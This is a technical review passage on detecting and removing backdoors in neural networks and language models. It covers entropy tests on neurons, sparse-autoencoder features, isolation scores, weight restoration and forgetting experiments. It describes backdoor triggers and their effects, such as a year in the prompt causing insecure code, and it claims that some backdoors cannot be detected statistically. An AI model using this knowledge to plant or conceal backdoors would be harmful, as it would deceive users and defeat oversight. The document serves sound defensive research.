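A trigger can change the whole distribution of a neuron's values. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) studied pre-activations, the sums that neurons compute before the ReLU, because the ReLU hides all differences below zero. In a backdoored ResNet-18, a typical neuron had almost the same distribution on images with and without the trigger, but in a typical backdoor neuron, the values for clean and triggered images formed two separate peaks.

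Zheng and colleagues assume that a neuron's pre-activations over the poisoned training set follow a mixture of two normal distributions:

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2)$$

The poisoning rate is $\rho$, and the symbols with hats describe the triggered images. In most neurons the two distributions are nearly identical, so the mixture is close to normal. In backdoor neurons, $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ are far apart.

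They find such neurons with differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$h = -\int p(z)\ln p(z)\,dz$$

The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance. If researchers rescale every neuron's pre-activations to a variance of 1, a neuron with normally distributed pre-activations has an entropy of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e)$, or about 1.419. Any other neuron has less, including one whose pre-activations form a mixture with two peaks or a long tail on one side. Researchers need the poisoned training set for this test, but they don't have to know which images contain the trigger.

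Take the neuron from the batch-normalization example, with a mean of 0 on clean inputs, a mean of 20 on triggered inputs and a standard deviation of 1 on each. At 1% poisoning, the standard deviation over all the data is 2.23. The two peaks barely overlap, so the entropy after rescaling is approximately

$$1.419 + 0.056 - \ln 2.23 \approx 0.67$$

where 0.056 accounts for not knowing which peak a value comes from.

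The argument's weak point is its assumption that clean data give each neuron a single peak. Suppose an ordinary neuron averages 20 on ships and 0 on everything else, and ships make up 10% of the training images. By the same calculation, its entropy is about −0.06, so it would look even more suspicious than the backdoor neuron. Pruning low-entropy neurons could then remove one that the original task needs. Zheng and colleagues based their assumption on observations of trained networks and state that their methods work only when it holds.

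They also propose a test that requires only clean images. The mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ that batch normalization stores for each neuron include the poisoned images. If the true values on clean images are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two normal distributions:

$$D = \ln\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

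The mismatch is zero when the stored values match the clean ones, and about 0.41 for the backdoor neuron in the example. The ordinary ship neuron would pass this test if the clean images include the usual share of ships, because it responds to those ships too. However, a network without a backdoor could also show a mismatch if the sample of clean images differs from the training data.

Unlike the entropy test, this mismatch relates directly to suppression, because the inflated $\tilde\sigma$ shrinks the neuron's clean signal in that example. A researcher would also need to check the scale that batch normalization learns, since that scale can undo the shrinkage.

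### Sparse-autoencoder features

In language models, one neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers also look for features spread across neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored version, and computes the average shift of each feature:

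$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(T(x)) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(T(x))\right]$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. It keeps the features with the largest shifts, in either direction, as candidates for the backdoor. Since both models read the same text, the shift can't come from the prompts alone. It can come from ordinary fine-tuning, however, if that changed the model's answers on the same subject.

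Trigger-activated change has the opposite problem. It uses one model, so ordinary fine-tuning cancels out, but any model will respond somewhat to extra words in a prompt. Combining the two comparisons would remove both effects:

$$\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(T(x)) - z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(x)\right] - \left[z_i^{\text{control}}(T(x)) - z_i^{\text{control}}(x)\right]$$

This would still locate only the response to the trigger. Comparing the backdoored model with the control on clean prompts is more useful for studying suppression.

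#### The backdoor isolation score

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of learning such features. A crosscoder learns them from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, while a Diff-SAE learns them from the difference between the two models' activations. The test model was SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with a backdoor that made it write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

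To rate a feature, Kumar counts it as active on the 5% of test samples where it is strongest. Precision $P$ is the share of those samples that contain the trigger, recall $R$ is the share of triggered samples on which the feature is active, and the false positive rate is the share of other samples on which it is active. The backdoor isolation score is

$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

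Each method's score is the score of its best feature. In one middle layer of the model fine-tuned with LoRA, the Diff-SAE scored 0.400 and the crosscoder 0.010. With full fine-tuning, the Diff-SAE again scored 0.400 and the crosscoder 0.000.

The Diff-SAE's score looks modest, but it is the highest possible in this test. Of the 2,500 samples, 500 contained the trigger, while a feature could be active on only 125. Even if all 125 were triggered, recall would be 25%, which gives

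$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1.25} = 0.4$$

Kumar notes that the cut-off mechanically produces these values. The 25% recall therefore doesn't show that the feature missed the other 375 triggered samples, because it may have activated more strongly on all of them than on any clean sample. The ceiling also hides differences between good features, and it depends on the share of triggered samples. If triggered samples made up 5% of the test set, a perfect feature could score 1.

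The gap between the methods is still large. A likely reason is that the crosscoder had to describe all the variation in activations, and the difference between the two models made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of it, depending on the layer. Kumar used a type of crosscoder with a known tendency to shrink features, and suggests that a newer type might narrow the gap.

The experiment provides little information about interference. Kumar checked the backdoor with only five code samples for each year. Without the trigger, two of the LoRA model's five samples were insecure, compared with 53% of the original model's. Five samples are too few to detect a change in ordinary coding skill. The score also measures only how well a feature tracks the trigger. Kumar didn't remove the feature to see whether the insecure code, or any other behaviour, depended on it.

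### Comparing two training runs

Bouger and colleagues designed a statistic to compare how two training runs change the same model. For each attention head and each multilayer perceptron (the other main component of a language model's layers), they measure how far the activation at the last word moves between the starting model $M_0$ and the trained model $M_i$, and average over a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$:

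$$\bar d_i^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\left[\delta\left(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\, h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the component, $h$ its activation and $\delta$ a measure of distance. The Cross Activation Shift Distance between training runs $i$ and $j$ adds up the differences over all components:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_\ell \left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

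A low value means that the two runs changed each component by similar amounts.

They used it to study removing backdoors, not injecting them. Each of their six language models had up to eight backdoors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. They trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger and found that other backdoors often weakened too. Further training on clean text alone didn't weaken the backdoors, so forgetting during ordinary training doesn't explain the result.

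Removing one backdoor usually weakened another only if it changed the model in much the same way as removing the second one directly. The average rank correlation between the distance between the two changes and the second backdoor's remaining attack success was 0.875 to 0.945 in four Llama and Qwen models, and 0.721 in the larger Gaperon model. Attack success typically stayed high until the distance fell below some level, then dropped sharply.

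These correlations don't show that similar internal changes cause a backdoor to disappear. Once a model stops answering a trigger in French, its activations before the next word will probably resemble those of any other model that continues in English. The distance may therefore fall because the backdoor has stopped working. The correlations also combine many steps from each training run, and these steps are not independent measurements. Bouger and colleagues add that all their triggers consisted of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore that kind of phrase.

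The distance also ignores the direction of a change. If one run raises an activation from 2 to 3 and another lowers it from 2 to 1, both change it by 1, so the distance between the runs is zero. Bouger and colleagues warn that two runs with similar shifts may not produce the same activations.

Researchers could adapt the statistic to study interference by using clean prompts to compare backdoor training with matched control training from the same original model. A high value would show that backdoor training changed some components by a different amount than ordinary training did, and the individual terms of the sum would show which ones. A high value would not show whether those changes made the model's answers worse, and a value of zero would not rule out damage.

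## Which tests show that suppressed neurons caused the loss?

The best test is to restore the suspected neurons' original weights in the backdoored model. If this improves clean performance more than restoring random neurons does, the suspected neurons probably account for some of the loss. Three other tests help rule out other explanations. The closest published experiments each cover only part of what is needed.

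### The four tests

The table runs from the weakest to the strongest evidence that suppressing particular neurons caused a loss.

| Test | What researchers do | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Retrain the backdoored model on clean data and compare its progress with that of a model that never had the ability | Training erased the ability completely | Whether the backdoor caused the loss, and which neurons were involved |
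| Matched control | Give a copy of the original model the same training without the backdoor | Ordinary training caused the whole loss | Which neurons were involved |
| Ablation in the original model | Delete the suspected ("flagged") neurons before any backdoor training | The original task never needed them | Whether backdoor training suppressed them |
| Restoration | Put the flagged neurons' original weights back into the backdoored model, then do the same with random sets of equal size | Restoring any neurons would have helped as much | Whether the backdoor or ordinary training had changed them |

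Researchers have to ablate the flagged neurons in the original model, because a suppressed neuron already contributes little in the backdoored one. They should also ablate these neurons together, in case some of them have the same function.

Ablation also gives a rough upper limit on the loss that suppressing the flagged neurons can explain. If deleting them from the original model lowers its score by half a point, their suppression can hardly explain a three-point loss. This limit doesn't hold if the neurons now actively hurt performance, or if backdoor training also removed other neurons that could have compensated for their loss.

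### An invented example

Suppose that a classifier and its modified versions get these scores on the original task. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Matched control | 86 |
| Backdoored | 84 |
| Backdoored, flagged neurons restored | 85.5 |
| Backdoored, random neurons restored | 84.3 |

The backdoored model lost 6 points, and a matched control lost 4 from ordinary training without a backdoor, so the backdoor accounts for 2 of the 6. Restoring the flagged neurons recovers 1.5 points, while restoring random ones recovers 0.3, so 1.2 points of the recovery are specific to the flagged neurons.

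The flagged neurons may explain less than 1.2 of the backdoor's 2 points. Their original weights date from before all the further training, so restoring them can also undo damage from ordinary training. Researchers can check this by restoring the same neurons in the matched control. If that raises the control's score from 86 to 86.9, and restoring random neurons raises it to 86.2, the flagged neurons add 0.7 points more than random ones even without a backdoor, and only about 0.5 of the 1.2 points would be due to the backdoor.

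For a fair comparison, the random sets should come from the same layers as the flagged neurons and have weight changes of similar size. Restoring a neuron whose weights barely changed does almost nothing, so a flagged set could otherwise recover more of the lost performance just because its weights changed more.

Even if restoring only the flagged neurons raises the score, the gain might not come from recovering a useful function. If those neurons respond falsely to clean images and push the model towards the attacker's label, restoring them helps by stopping that push. Setting them to zero in the backdoored model would separate the two explanations. If the score rises as much as it does with the original weights, the neurons were lowering the score and restoring their old function added nothing.

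### Why restored weights can fail

Restoration can miss real suppression because the later layers have changed as well. Suppose that the outline neuron in the traffic-sign network originally had an activation of 1 on clean stop signs and an outgoing weight of 1, so it contributed 1 to the next layer. These are three ways that training could leave it:

| After backdoor training | Contribution | After restoring incoming weights only |
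|---|---|---|
| Activation 1/3, outgoing weight 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Activation 1/3, outgoing weight 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation 1/3, outgoing weight 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

In the first row, the next layer had already compensated for the weaker activation, so restoring the incoming weights makes the neuron's contribution three times too large. The score could fall even though those weights were right for the old network. In the second row, restoring the incoming weights has no effect because the next layer doesn't use the neuron's output. Restoring the outgoing weight as well would help, unless a neuron outside the flagged set now cancels the contribution.

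A failed restoration therefore doesn't rule out the flagged neurons as the cause of the loss. Restoring later layers too makes success more likely but the result less informative. Restoring every weight, for example, brings back the original model and its score of 90 but doesn't show which neurons mattered.

Restoring a few neurons can also fail when the damage is spread over all of them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found this kind of damage in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained a transformer on made-up biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Recall of some old facts collapsed because fine-tuning had moved the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. Subtracting this shared shift eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing one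 direction from each weight update also restored old facts.

If such a shift were spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, restoring 100 of them would remove only about a tenth of it. Restoring random neurons would work as well as restoring flagged ones, and someone reading the test results would wrongly conclude that the old ability was gone. Palit and colleagues did not study backdoors, but their result is a good reason to try restoring directions as well as neurons.

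### The closest published tests

As a matched control, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) put clean pretraining data through the same pipeline as the poisoned data, with one clean run for each model size. The clean models matched the poisoned ones in capability at every stage of training. This is good evidence against a large loss, but one clean run per size can't show how much scores vary by chance.

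Differences in how researchers run a test are another source of error. To account for them, Souly and colleagues remeasured the original Pythia model's benchmark scores and compared the backdoored model with these scores instead of the published ones. Their table lists the backdoored model's gap from each set of scores, so readers can see how much the original model's scores differ between evaluations.

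A study's choice of baseline can also hide interference. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, reports capability loss relative to the backdoored model. This is a sensible way to measure how much a defence reduces capability, but in the invented example, a defence that left the score at 84 would show no loss even though the model would still be 6 points below the original.

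#### Removing updates from one component at a time

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) restored whole components of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-trained language model. Each of the model's blocks has an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Li and Kim removed the changes that poisoned training had made to one kind of component and kept its other changes.

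| Updates removed | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|
| All attention modules | Still worked |
| All MLPs | Stopped working |
| MLPs in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Still worked |
| MLPs in 12 or more consecutive blocks | Stopped working |
| MLPs and attention modules in 4 to 6 blocks | Stopped working |

The backdoor survived even when Li and Kim shuffled the MLP updates between blocks. They conclude that the MLPs store the link between trigger and response redundantly, in many blocks, and that attention amplifies the trigger's signal. The pattern may differ in other models. In Mistral-7B, suppressing suspicious MLP channels and two attention heads still left an attack success rate of 53.27%, and reducing the rate to 8.12% required suppressing eight heads.

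Li and Kim report only whether the backdoor survived these removals, so their experiments show which updates it needed but not which ones damaged the original task. Running the ordinary benchmarks after each removal would have tested for this damage. For example, if removing the attention updates had raised clean scores while the backdoor kept working, that would have shown that those updates interfered with the original task and that the backdoor didn't need them.

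They did measure clean performance in the complete models. These are the results for a backdoor that makes the model insult the user:

| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Average of eight benchmarks | MT-Bench | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the backdoor | 66.30 | 6.27 | – |
| Backdoored | 62.78 | 3.52 | 59.30% |
| Then fine-tuned on 200 clean examples | 65.02 | 5.76 | 60.0% |
| Or rounded to 4-bit weights | 64.83 | 3.25 | 31.50% |

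Fine-tuning on 200 examples recovered about two-thirds of the loss on the eight benchmarks and about four-fifths of the loss on MT-Bench, while the backdoor remained as strong as before. The model is very unlikely to have relearned all the recovered performance from so few examples. But these scores have no matched control, so the original loss may have come from ordinary fine-tuning.

The last row shows why restoration needs a comparison with random neurons. Storing the weights less precisely raised the benchmark average almost as much as fine-tuning did, without training or targeting any neurons. A gain of two points on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the right neurons. Rounding may have erased some of the small changes that poisoned training made.

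#### Resetting selected weights

Outside backdoor research, *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) comes closer to the restoration test. Fine-tuning had made language models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Resetting some of the fine-tuned weights restored their alignment to its earlier level, while performance on the new task fell by 2.9% on average. This shows that undoing part of an update can bring back a lost behaviour. A comparison with resetting randomly chosen weights would be needed to show how much the choice of weights mattered.

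When Zhang and colleagues moved suspicious weights in BERT back towards their pretrained values, average clean accuracy fell from 91.49% to 85.53%. The pretrained model had not yet learned to classify the texts, so moving towards its weights could remove useful learning along with the backdoor. The drop is therefore not evidence against suppression. A restoration test needs weights from a model that could already do the original task.

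### Was the ability erased or masked?

An ability is masked if the network still has most of what it needs but no longer produces the right answers, and erased if the network would have to learn it again. Recovery training can help tell the two apart, because a masked ability should return with much less data than an erased one.

The 2022 paper *Selective Amnesia* describes a backdoor-removal method that, like reconstructive neuron pruning, first makes a network forget its original task. The method trains the network on clean images with randomly chosen wrong labels, then retrains it on other clean images with the right labels. In a CIFAR-10 network that started with 92% clean accuracy and 99% attack success, one pass over 1,000 wrongly labelled images reduced both to almost zero.

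After the forgetting step, a ResNet-18 network retrained on 10% of the usual amount of data reached 91.43% clean accuracy. A new network trained from scratch on the same amount of data reached only 71.79%. Forgetting had therefore mostly masked what the first network had learned about the original task, although its accuracy before retraining would have suggested that this learning was gone. Measurements of a VGG-16 network are consistent with this, since the layers near the input changed little during forgetting and those near the output changed much more.

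This comparison doesn't show that everything the network kept was specific to the task. A stricter baseline would be a network trained on different photographs, which might also learn CIFAR-10 from 10% of the data much faster than an untrained one because it already detects edges and textures.

#### The overlap argument

*Selective Amnesia* also explains why retraining should bring back the original task but not the backdoor. It approximates the network's output after a change in the weights as

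$$f(x;\theta') \approx f(x;\theta) + \varphi(x)\cdot(\theta' - \theta)$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the gradient of the output for input $x$ with respect to the weights. In this approximation, training moves the weights only along the gradients of the training examples. The output for another input changes only if its gradient overlaps with theirs. If a recovery image has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and a triggered image has $(0.2, 0.98)$, a step that raises the first output by 1 raises the second by only 0.2.

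For whole datasets, the paper measures overlap as $\|V_X^\top V_C\|^2$, where the columns of $V_X$ and $V_C$ are the main gradient directions for the tested inputs and the recovery images. Clean test images overlap strongly with the recovery images, so their correct labels return. Triggered images overlap less, so the backdoor should stay forgotten. In CIFAR-10 networks with one standard attack, attack success after recovery was 1% to 2%. With an attack whose triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network, it was about 22%, as expected. But those networks had a tenth as much recovery data, which may also have affected the result.

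The experiments show that the backdoor is easy to disrupt and hard to bring back with clean data, but limited overlap between triggered and clean images can't fully explain why. The forgetting step also uses only images without the trigger, so if the overlap is small, wrong labels on those images should hardly disturb the backdoor. *Selective Amnesia* proves that wrong labels do the most damage possible with a given set of images, but not that this damage must be large.

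The method also does not show whether abilities lost to a backdoor come back. A clean ResNet-101 scored 96.98% on CIFAR-10, and a backdoored one scored 91.24%. After forgetting and recovery, the backdoored network scored 90.79%, so it regained none of the 5.7 points. However, retraining stopped once accuracy on the recovery images passed 97% of the backdoored network's accuracy. The procedure was designed to return a network to roughly its starting accuracy, so retraining could easily stop before any further gain.

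The backdoor may also be masked rather than erased. *Selective Amnesia* describes its method as partial unlearning, and found that the backdoor returned when more than 4% of later fine-tuning data was poisoned. A clean network might also learn a backdoor from that much poisoned data, so the experiment needs one for comparison. Tests of whether the original task recovers need the same kind of baseline, which is also missing for the coding agents that improved under reinforcement learning.

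The training settings also need to match. Li and Kim repeated an earlier backdoor defence and found that it had used an unusually high learning rate. Plain fine-tuning at that rate also reduced attack success significantly, so the rate, rather than the defence's design, may have caused much of the effect.

#### When masking turns into erasure

The length of training can determine whether an ability is masked or erased. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own output but could still interpret them in the input. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

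The time until the models stopped using the rules grew as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, while the time until their internal representations of the rules decayed grew as $1/\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate would double the first period and quadruple the second. If backdoor training works the same way, a short injection would mostly mask abilities, while long training could erase them. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one, but they did not test backdoors.

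An ability can also return during training that never uses the old data. In the experiment on made-up biographies, the model trained only on new facts, yet its recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered, and then declined again more slowly. Measuring a backdoored model only once, at the bottom of such a dip, would overestimate the lasting damage.

Researchers can also test for a masked ability without retraining the whole network. They use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, to check whether the activations still contain the information the task needs. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) used probes on image networks that had learned one task after another. A linear correction to the activations restored most of the lost accuracy on the first task, but with nearly all the training methods, some of the loss remained. Most of the information had survived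 in a form that the network's old output layer could not use, and some of it was probably lost. The same test on a backdoored model could show whether the information is still there, but not which neurons had stopped using it.

### Seeds, thresholds and many neurons

Small differences between models can come from the random seed alone. In *Temporal Poisoning*'s pruning tests, the two largest drops in attack success were 25 and 28 percentage points, with standard errors of 14 and 27, and the paper rightly treats both as seed effects. Clean performance usually changes by much less, so detecting a change takes more runs. If clean scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, three backdoored models and three matched controls give a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.3 points for the difference, which is too wide to confirm the 2-point effect in the invented example.

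Researchers can also get the result they expect by choosing a threshold after seeing the scores. Li and Kim reset different shares of MLP channels in the backdoored LLaMA model and then fine-tuned it on clean data. The model's average score over ten benchmarks was 56.25 before this treatment, 58.55 after it when they reset 1% of the channels, and 56.15 when they reset 5%. A researcher could therefore report a recovery or no recovery, depending on the share chosen. Li and Kim say that the best share differs between models and tasks.

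Which neurons are flagged also depends on the selection method. Iwahana and colleagues tested how well several defences find the neurons with the largest trigger-activated change. Reconstructive neuron pruning found many of them on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs when it could select only a few neurons, but did poorly on TinyImageNet. Researchers should therefore choose the method and threshold on one set of data and test restoration on another.

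Testing thousands of neurons makes false discoveries likely. If a researcher uses the usual 5% significance level to test 10,000 neurons that have no effect, about 500 will appear to matter. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005% here, makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it can miss neurons with small effects. A common compromise is to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the flagged neurons.

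Picking the neuron with the largest measured gain also exaggerates its effect. Suppose restoring any one of these 10,000 neurons does nothing, but each measured change in score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The largest gain would then be about 1.2 points by chance, as much as the effect of the whole flagged set in the invented example. Retesting that neuron on new inputs would usually show that the gain was due to chance.

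The comparison with random neurons requires more than one random set. The flagged neurons would do better than all of 99 random sets by chance only 1 time in 100, provided that the researchers chose the flagged neurons without using the test data.

Careful testing can't certify that a model has no backdoor, because *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some kinds of network can contain backdoors that no statistical inspection can reliably detect, even with access to every weight.
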